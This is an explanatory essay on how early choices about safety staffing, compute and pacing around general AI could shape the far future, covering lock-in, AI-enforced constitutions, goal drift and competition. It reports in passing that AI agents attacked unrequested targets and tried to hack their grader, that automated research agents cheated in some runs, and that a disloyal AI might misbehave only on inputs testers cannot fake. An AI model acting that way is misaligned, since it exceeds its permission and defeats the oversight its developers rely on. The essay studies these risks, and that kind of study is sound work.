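# How Early Choices about Researchers, Compute and Pace Shape the Long-Run Future of AI

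## What are the early decisions, and who makes them?

Some philosophers, AI researchers and heads of AI companies think that a few decisions made around the arrival of general artificial intelligence could affect civilisation for thousands or even millions of years. These are ordinary management and policy decisions: who works on making AI systems safe, how much computing power goes to that work rather than to building stronger systems, and how fast the strongest systems improve.

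Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced one such decision on 30 November 2026. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The argument that a six-week delay at one company could affect the world a million years later has several steps, and any of them may fail.

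### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, including AI research, about as well as skilled people. An employer could have such a system work competently as an accountant one week and a software engineer the next. Writers set different thresholds for AGI. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) assumes a system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it splits into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5 scored 57% on this test, with a zero for storing long-term memories. The test deliberately leaves out specialist knowledge, so a system could pass it and still be unable to do useful research. The ability to do research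 matters more for the long-run future, because AI that can do AI research could speed up further AI progress.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Chess programs already far outperform grandmasters, but only at chess.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Suppose one system takes a year to develop its successor, that successor takes six months to develop the next, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. Even an endless series of steps would then take only two years in total. Real progress would hit limits long before that, but this arithmetic is why people worry that such a process might leave little time. The industry calls AI building better AI "recursive self-improvement". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's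 chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. That last condition is much of what makes alignment difficult. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Some researchers define alignment more broadly. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) quotes a definition by Ngo and colleagues under which an aligned system's goals match human values or interests. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant would be aligned under the narrower definition but badly misaligned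 under the broader one.

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that are not aligned gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. The nearest official term is "loss of control". According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the International AI Safety Report uses this term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The term also covers events smaller than a takeover. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could seize the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be a very expensive loss of control, but it would be a takeover only if people could never undo it and the AI systems came to run the world.

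Compute is the computing power used to train, experiment on and run AI models. Engineers measure training compute in arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. These uses compete, because a cluster that is training a new model cannot run thousands of copies of an old one at the same time.

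Lead time is how long a developer or country can slow down, for example to work on safety, before a rival catches up. Mathur reported that Amodei puts the leading American companies a few months apart and Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the Chinese gap at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese laboratories could no longer stay close by learning from American models and reusing proven methods. On either estimate, a six-week delay would use up a good part of any lead Anthropic has over OpenAI, but little of the American lead over China.

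Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability advances, without necessarily stopping it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a small example, Anthropic's new rule that a newly trained model must wait 14 days before it helps with research on future models. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi passes on Daniel Eth's comparison, in which a pause is like stepping on the brakes and pacing is like choosing not to bolt a rocket engine to a car that is already going 65 miles an hour.

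### People, compute and time

Alignment needs researchers to think of methods and test them, and compute to train and run models in those tests. It also needs calendar time, because experiments take a while and each one depends on the results of the last. More of one can partly make up for a shortage of another.

Extra time is an easy substitute for extra researchers. If 100 researchers get six more weeks before the next model arrives, they gain 600 person-weeks, or about eleven and a half years of one person's work, without any new hires.

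Substituting compute for researchers is a newer option. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested it directly by setting teams of five AI agents to work on ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the score and started again, for up to 48 hours. The study also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to write down an idea, which the research team then implemented. The people covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap to a perfect score than the best human idea did, after 6.4 hours of work on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared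 with $150 for a researcher.

The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The team also caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' runs and threw those runs out. Even after a generous allowance for the agents' advantages, much of the forty-fold price difference remains. The agents used compute to search for a fix, after people had decided what counted as a fault and built the benchmarks to measure it.

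*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why that remaining human part may resist automation. Some research tasks have answers that any competent person can check, such as whether a proof is valid. In others, human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways. For example, researchers may have to judge whether good behaviour on a laboratory honesty test predicts how a far more capable model will behave when the stakes are real. They may also have to decide how much more ten experiments that point to safety are worth than one, if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption. Agents trained to win human approval will make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Most sciences correct such errors by trial, but here the trial might be the release of a misaligned system, with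 no second attempt.

These results are broadly consistent. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about work without such benchmarks. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) extends the worry to the case where people hand over all alignment research to an AI. Building that AI is then the last alignment work people do, and they have to get it right themselves.

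A simple model shows how much the unautomated part can matter. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI research consists of many tasks. AI systems running on compute can do some of them, only people can do the rest, and plenty of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. A number σ between 0 and 1 sets how poorly. Take σ = 1/2 for illustration, and let AI be able to do half the tasks. Research output R is then

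R = 1 / (½ · 1/a + ½ · 1/h)

where a is the work done on each automated task and h the work done on each human one. With a and h both at 1, output is 1. Multiply a by a thousand and output still falls just short of 2. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be 10, and higher again once people moved across from the jobs they no longer had to do. So extra compute soon stops helping unless AI also becomes able to do more kinds of task. The model leaves out the compute that experiments consume, which may be a bottleneck of its own.

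Some processes cannot be sped up by adding staff or chips. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* points out that more intelligence does not let people learn early what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it. Much of what society would want to do as general AI arrives, such as passing laws or learning whom to trust, is limited in the same way.

### Who controls them

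Company leaders have the most direct control over all three, because they assign staff, divide compute and decide when training starts. Competition limits their freedom, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described in July. In September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) remarked that Anthropic had promised to do only one thing by itself, which was to let outside evaluators in, and that any real slowdown depended on others. The November delay partly addresses that complaint, but it is only six weeks.

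Governments can order changes to the timetable. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. Those orders restricted who could use finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. Export controls on chips also affect how much compute other countries have. Rival companies that want to agree on a common speed limit would need an antitrust exemption from Washington, according to Infobae. Governments also employ alignment researchers, including Bowkis and three co-authors at Britain's AI Security Institute.

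Investors and grantmakers have rather different powers. Investors pay for compute. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and shareholders who have invested that much will have views about delays. Foundations and public agencies mostly pay for people. A grant can cover a researcher's salary for years, but it will rarely buy a cluster as large as those the leading companies use.

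Individual researchers control only their own labour, but they can choose who to work for and say why. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had by then signed a petition asking Washington to support international work on pacing. Researchers can also apply pressure more quietly when they turn down job offers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new hires to tell the companies they rejected which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is an employer's account of its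 own positive influence, and candidates have an obvious reason to tell an employer what it likes to hear. Still, the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete so hard for staff.

### From a staffing decision to the far future

The argument that early choices have very long effects has two premises. First, early choices about people, compute and time affect how the transition to general AI and beyond turns out. Second, that transition determines which lasting outcome follows, such as permanent rule by misaligned machines or a constitution that loyal AI systems enforce indefinitely. If both premises are true, the effects of the early choices last as long as those outcomes do.

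Forethought, a research organisation, has published the fullest statements of this view. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hold that some of the most important features of the future are open now but could become fixed fairly soon. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) sets three conditions for an effect: it could easily have gone otherwise, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. The essay estimates that this century will settle about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. This is one author's considered guess, and nobody can measure this variance.

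The factors multiply, at least roughly. Suppose there is an even chance that lasting outcomes are possible at all, an even chance that events around general AI decide which one comes about, and a set of choices that would improve the odds of a good one by two percentage points if both are true. The expected improvement is then half a percentage point. Someone who cares about millions of years of civilisation may find that enormous. But if any factor is close to zero, so is the result, however long the future may be.

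Over long enough periods, later events may swamp the effects of anything done today, as they have for nearly every empire and creed so far. People who think about the far future call this the "wash out" objection. Forethought replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past turmoil does not prove future turmoil, but it gives no reason to think that history will settle too. That requires an account of how AI could lock in a set of institutions or values.

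The decisive stage may also come later. If a superintelligence could overturn whatever general AI had settled, the choices that count would be those made close to its arrival, perhaps by AI systems. Today's staffing plans would then matter only to the extent that they affect those later choices. Forethought's 2023 paper assumes roughly human-level AI and treats superintelligence as unimportant to its argument. But its claims are about what would be feasible once general AI exists, not whether anyone would build such lasting institutions or whether they would be possible straight away.

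Finally, the choices may not change the risks much. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that future risks depend on the rate of progress, technical methods, the decisions of governments and societies, and how well countries coordinate. Amodei goes further, maintaining that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's best standards badly inadequate. The objection has force, since showing that carelessness raises a risk does not show that care can nearly eliminate it. But it counts more against modest measures than against the idea that choices matter, because someone who thinks six weeks is far too little may think that a much longer delay would help a great deal. Governments may also choose badly. The *International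 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

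## How could a civilisation with general AI become stable for a very long time?

No government has lasted for more than a small part of human history. Governments usually end because foreign armies invade, a leader dies and the successor disagrees with them, new technology favours new values, or soldiers or citizens rebel. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that general AI could let a government deal with all of these threats. One of their examples is the pharaoh Akhenaten, who stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten. He had no way to make later rulers continue his plan, and the old religion gradually came back after his death. A ruler with permanently loyal AI officials might be able to make successors continue such a plan.

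### What counts as lock-in

A stable state is very likely to last for an extremely long time. Lock-in is the event that brings a civilisation into such a state, or at least narrows down where it will end up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one such event. Another would be many independent groups of space settlers leaving in different directions, if they could never again coordinate.

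This definition depends on what is likely to happen, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by what is almost impossible to change. If a government staffed every office with AI systems built to dislike constitutional amendments, those systems would have the power to amend the constitution but would never use it. It would be unclear whether change was "possible", but it would clearly be improbable. The paper that proposes the definition acknowledges a drawback, which is that it treats a dictator's rash decree the same way as the settled view of a society that has thought about its values for centuries and remains willing to reconsider.

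In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, written for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill considers this the best definition available but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a trap with no way out, when the central worry is often that people in power could change course and won't. Defining lock-in as a condition that persists doesn't work well either, because a society that swings between boom and bust forever never stays in one condition, though its range of futures may be very narrow. An event can also matter permanently without fixing anything straight away. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after aligned superintelligence arrived, its government might change many times, but which country had won could still affect how good the distant future was. In a note to *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that contains the essay, MacAskill adds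 that the term confused readers of drafts and may lead people to underestimate what smaller changes of direction can achieve.

So MacAskill relies instead on persistent path-dependence, which covers effects that are avoidable, lasting and predictably good or bad. The last condition excludes many effects that meet the first two. If a coin toss fixed the colour of the world's flag for a million years, the result would be avoidable and lasting, but nobody would have reason to care about it.

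### An AI-enforced constitution

MacAskill illustrates the technical argument with a country, company or alliance that dominates the world after general AI arrives and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then gives the AI the means to do so, for example by building all police and military systems to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AI. It stores copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how the AI behaves, in many places. From time to time it reloads an original copy to check that the working systems, which have kept learning, still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

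The plan requires the founders' intentions to survive as information. Written laws preserve only a little of what their authors thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. An AI could discuss hard cases with the founders at length and then answer new questions as they would have. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that error correction could keep such a system intact for billions of years.

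A rough calculation suggests that error correction could preserve digital data for a billion years. Suppose each bit in a computer's memory has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. Over a billion years, an unprotected bit will almost certainly flip at least once. Suppose instead that the computer stores three copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value once a day. An error then lasts only if at least two copies flip on the same day, but a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still pick up about two million lasting errors over that time. With five copies, at least three must flip on the same day, and the chance of even one lasting error in the petabyte falls to about 1 in 10,000. This assumes that errors are independent and that someone keeps replacing worn-out hardware. An earthquake can destroy all five copies together, so an institution would also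 need duplicates on other continents.

It must also have AI systems that carry out those intentions. Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face a relatively easy version of the problem. Human-level systems would be good enough for its purposes. With no rivals to outpace, it could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying a system's internal workings closely. It could also accept an imperfect match, because its founders might well prefer an AI that mostly shares their values to an endless line of human successors who may not. If alignment fails anyway, they expect that misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world, so ordinary politics would not return.

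The stored copies are mainly for new and high-stakes decisions. The institution would start up a copy that had not had a chance to drift, and brief it. Since a briefing can be slanted, the institution could brief several copies in different ways, let some of them comment on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer. AI systems doing routine work would aim to do whatever this slower process would recommend, and the institution could reset them frequently.

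Finally, the institution must survive external threats. Ord has put the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 63% chance of suffering at least one over a million years. But the worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops. AI systems do not need food, and could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared. The ageing Sun will not end life on Earth for a billion years or more, which leaves plenty of time to move elsewhere.

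An institution could use AI surveillance to guard against human opponents. When Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote, renting eight chips with roughly the computing speed of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. They expect the price to fall so far that a rich AI economy could assign an AI watcher to every person, though they doubt it would need to. Preventing people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space might be enough. Their main doubt is about hacking, which could do more damage in a highly centralised world. None of this requires banning elections, since an institution could be immune to coups and still let voters change its policies.

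A version of the plan might work without a single dominant power. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI to uphold a treaty, provided each could verify what the other had built. A country could also bind only itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would also hurt the country that made the commitment.

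### Would the AI's goals drift?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storage and outside disruption solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing the same goals. Error correction protects a file from damage, but it does not stop an AI from changing as it learns, and an AI that runs a country has to learn. If its goals were stored in a separate part of the system, the institution could guard that part. But human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AI is similar, any new experience might shift its goals slightly. The meaning of a goal can also change. For example, an AI told to protect "persons" might change its mind about who counts as a person after it meets its first digital minds.

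Experiments on present-day agents suggest how this could happen. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages and news pressed them to favour low emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its goal, while the newer models barely drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over partway through, giving them the record of the older model's drift. Two of them, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally continued the drift. Others often seemed to identify the right goal but pursued it badly, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal. In a harder test, where agents had to switch goals after 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered from the inherited record.

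This drift came from what the agents had read, and their weights did not change, so restarting them without the record would remove the drift. That supports the plan to consult fresh copies. But a fresh copy asked to settle a constitutional dispute must first read some history, which could be centuries of decisions by systems that had already drifted.

Over very long periods, it matters a great deal whether small shifts add up or something keeps pulling them back. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports the second pattern in conversations with language models, where drift levelled off as the conversations went on and reminders of the goal reduced it. Keeping an untouched original version of the AI might work like a permanent reminder. But even a long conversation covers very little of what an AI would encounter while governing for a million years.

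Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could remain stable even if individual AI systems did not. A majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds would cancel out most random errors. To find systematic errors, the institution could run copies of the systems through thousands of simulated crises. These tests could miss a disloyal AI that misbehaved only when it saw something the testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. The institution would then have to supervise the AI whenever such an input appeared or, if the science allowed, read its intentions from its internal workings.

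As a last resort, the institution could keep its AI systems away from anything that might change their goals. At the extreme, it would stop progress in philosophy, or in technology and society generally. Such an institution might be very stable, but few people would want to found one. Institutions that kept doing philosophy might all reach similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. In that case, only institutions that refused some kinds of inquiry could preserve a wide variety of values.

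They think an institution could probably eliminate practically any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it is probably possible for a society to remain stable for a trillion years, and they put the chance that this is possible at no less than 20%. They do not claim to have ruled out every source of drift, and they accept that hardly anyone may want to create an institution whose goals could not be changed later.

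### Other ways to become stable

Stability might also arise without such a plan. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the world's values could settle by default if people stopped ageing, technology stopped causing upheavals, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and no goal made an AI better at gaining power. MacAskill discusses several developments of this kind.

Very long lives would let the same people stay in charge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that suggests death matters less. It found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, evidently because most lose power in other ways. An immortal ruler would still need loyal enforcers, and AI could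 supply them. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate his personality closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

Values can also outlive the people who hold them. Developers may be able to choose the beliefs of AI systems more precisely than parents have ever been able to choose their children's, and MacAskill expects AI systems to make up the vast majority of new beings. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely supported the regime and needed little policing. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. If moral progress depends partly on young people rejecting their elders' views, a well-meaning generation that designed its successors to share its morals might end that progress.

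People might alter themselves too. A zealot could choose to become incapable of doubting a religion, or someone could adopt a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep that wish. Such changes would be easiest for digital minds, whose beliefs engineers could edit directly. They would affect the long-run future mainly if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

New technology can also upset an established order. The printing press helped to spread Protestantism, and farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Such changes would end at technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has invented every major technology. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid mistakes that might remove them from power.

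Concentrated power would remove outside rivals. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody enforces. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will probably form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence, since all of those bodies still have rivals or members that can leave. A singleton could prevent arms races, but if it went bad there would be no neighbours to intervene, take in refugees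 or set a better example. A singleton would not have to be permanent, since even a world dictator might choose to give up power.

Several powers could also coexist indefinitely if defence were much easier than attack. Nuclear weapons have this effect despite being purely destructive, because even a much stronger country does not want to be hit by one. MacAskill thinks, without much confidence, that star systems would probably be easy to defend. An invader would have to move its forces across light-years in plain view, knowing only where its targets had been years earlier. The defender could also surround the system with dust, and hitting even one grain at close to the speed of light would cause a violent explosion.

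If that is right, whoever first received a star system could keep it indefinitely. Under a "finders keepers" rule, most of space would go to whichever groups were strongest when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. Later trades and gifts would still start from that first allocation. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, because sending small probes to every reachable galaxy at nearly the speed of light would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. MacAskill does not count secure borders alone as lock-in, since ideas could still spread across them.

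### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A government would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can very probably hold power for 10 years. It uses that decade to make another 20 years in power very likely, and those 20 years to do the same for a further 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

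Making each period twice as long as the last is not quite enough for a government to last forever. Suppose the first period is ten years and the government has a 95% chance of surviving each period. Its chance of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, is 42%. Its chance of surviving a trillion years is about 15%, and the chance keeps falling towards zero over longer times. If the government also halves the risk with each period, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 90%.

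In general, if h(t) is the risk of collapse per year at time t, the chance of surviving until then is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

As MacAskill notes, survival forever has a positive probability only if the integral of the yearly risk stays finite as t grows, which requires that risk to fall faster than 1/t. The government with a constant 5% risk per period does not meet this condition.

It is uncertain whether any real government could keep reducing its risks so quickly, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons why the process would at least be easy to begin. The government could spread the cost over many decades and develop the technology along the way. It could also put off deciding exactly which values to preserve. A coalition might readily agree to keep things stable for a decade, even if it would never agree to a permanent constitution.

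The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. A group might need only enough power to be confident of controlling the next stage. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. He thinks the American founders may conceivably have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on their liberal ideas. This would also involve a lot of luck, since the founders' influence would have depended on a technological race more than two centuries after their deaths.

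### How much could this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that this century will settle about a third of the variance in the future's value. For example, if the long-run future were equally likely to be excellent or worthless, someone who knew how this century's events had turned out might put the odds at about 79 to 21, one way or the other. That would be a large shift from even odds, but the outcome would still be uncertain.

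The estimate depends first on timing. In August 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave general AI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over 1 in 3. He also thought it more likely than not that advanced AI would lead to explosive technological and industrial growth. Such growth could bring many of the stabilising technologies within a few years of one another and turn one country's small lead into overwhelming power.

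The rest of the case is about motives. Leaders facing new weapons and sudden social change would want more surveillance and control just to get through the period safely, and the prospect of living for centuries would give them selfish reasons to keep it. Many rulers have tried to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Such examples support MacAskill's claim that people with the power to entrench their beliefs would use it, but they are weaker evidence that the results would last, since the Church later lost its religious monopoly in much of Europe.

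Someone else could accept all of this and estimate a tenth or a half instead of a third. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer a more general reason to expect stability eventually. If a civilisation had a constant 1 in 10,000 chance each year of entering a stable state, it would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding one for 100,000 years. But this argument is compatible with the decisive century coming long after this one, and it assumes that the yearly chance does not shrink.

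## Would competition, drift or shocks keep the future open?

An institution with loyal AI officials might deal with death, succession and rebellion, but it would still face competition from its neighbours. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks that advanced technology could largely remove other sources of change, but he concedes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that it is least likely to remove competition. Governments made up entirely of digital people, whose minds run as software, could still attack one another or bargain under the threat of attack.

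Competition would not necessarily keep the future open. Karnofsky distinguishes a world where events stay unpredictable from one where military competition rewards the same traits forever. In the second, the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive beings might end up populating most of the galaxy no matter who won each war, so life would be much the same everywhere even as borders and rulers kept changing.

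### Hanson's criticism

The economist Robin Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* responds to the case for lock-in made in MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson thinks the book mixes up two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any deviation from its wishes, or, with nobody in charge, competition might gradually make the "fittest" values the most common.

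Hanson doubts the takeover story because immortality neither eliminates rivals nor keeps values from changing. Until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their aims, and software can last forever but tends to rot. He thinks only a single AI that improved fast enough to outrun everybody else could take over in this way, and he has long been sceptical of such scenarios. Even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

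This is a good answer to anyone who infers stability from immortality alone, but a weaker one to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who rely on resets, voting among copies and a ruling institution that has already beaten its rivals. A billion years would also be long enough for nearly every purpose in this debate. Hanson's doubt about how one power would come to dominate is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how big an advantage the first developer of general AI would get, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

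Hanson also objects to MacAskill's remedy, which is to limit competition between countries while people work out which values are worth keeping. He replies that any central power strong enough to do this could impose permanent values itself, and guesses that it would make values converge much faster than competition would. MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem in his book. He writes that the world may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in later, and calls this the "lock-in paradox".

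### Futures that nobody chose

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies were larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, take up farming or die. Even if most of them had preferred the old way of life, they had no means of agreeing to keep it.

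Selection could work much faster on AI systems, because people or other AI systems can copy and modify them. Unchecked competition might favour systems that concentrate better, enjoy work more or are more afraid of underperforming. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds might lose conscious experience altogether if consciousness brought no economic advantage. The values developers gave the first systems would then have little effect on the values of the last.

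Assadi suspects that modern countries' apparent freedom to resist such pressure may not last. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for instance, although he thinks this puts them at a disadvantage. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then push it back towards subsistence. Slower technological change would also give selection more time to favour the practices that work best.

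Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements between states, or a defensive advantage large enough for communities to ignore their rivals. Suppose there is a 60% chance that no world government forms, a 50% chance that strong agreements then fail too, and a 50% chance that defenders lack such an advantage if both are missing. The chance of having none of the three is then 15%. Anyone who accepts these numbers, and thinks competition would win without such protection, must put the chance of an evolutionary future at 15% or more. Only someone very confident about at least one of the three protections can therefore dismiss the possibility. Assadi gives no estimate and does not assume that an evolutionary future would be bad.

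In July 2025, researchers held a workshop on which "equilibria" a society might reach after general AI. An equilibrium is an arrangement that tends to last because nobody can gain by abandoning it alone. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", beings that want to use all resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, reports that Carlsmith discussed two handicaps in that competition. Alignment may make AI systems slower or more expensive to build and run. Good values can also be a disadvantage in themselves, since someone who refuses to do certain things will refuse even when doing them would bring victory.

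Other speakers disagreed about how much competition would hurt ordinary people. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which two competing states can reach an equilibrium that maintains their citizens' welfare. The model shows that competition doesn't always have to harm citizens, but a world with many states, companies and AI systems may behave very differently.

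David Duvenaud, one of the organisers, thought afterwards that nobody had proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after general AI. He thought the best plan was still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". In May 2026, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* still listed the question of whether any equilibria would preserve "non-competitive human values".

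### Gradual disempowerment

Competition might also remove people from power without any war or AI revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. People can vote, strike and boycott, but the need for their work and spending protects them even when they do none of these.

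AI could weaken that protection if it became a better substitute for people in almost every role. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that let AI systems make decisions. Young people and employers would have less reason to invest in skills that AI was about to match, which would make switching to AI even more attractive. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have less need to keep its citizens productive or content. Voters could try to protect their position by law, but the companies gaining from automation would have more and more money to influence politics and public opinion.

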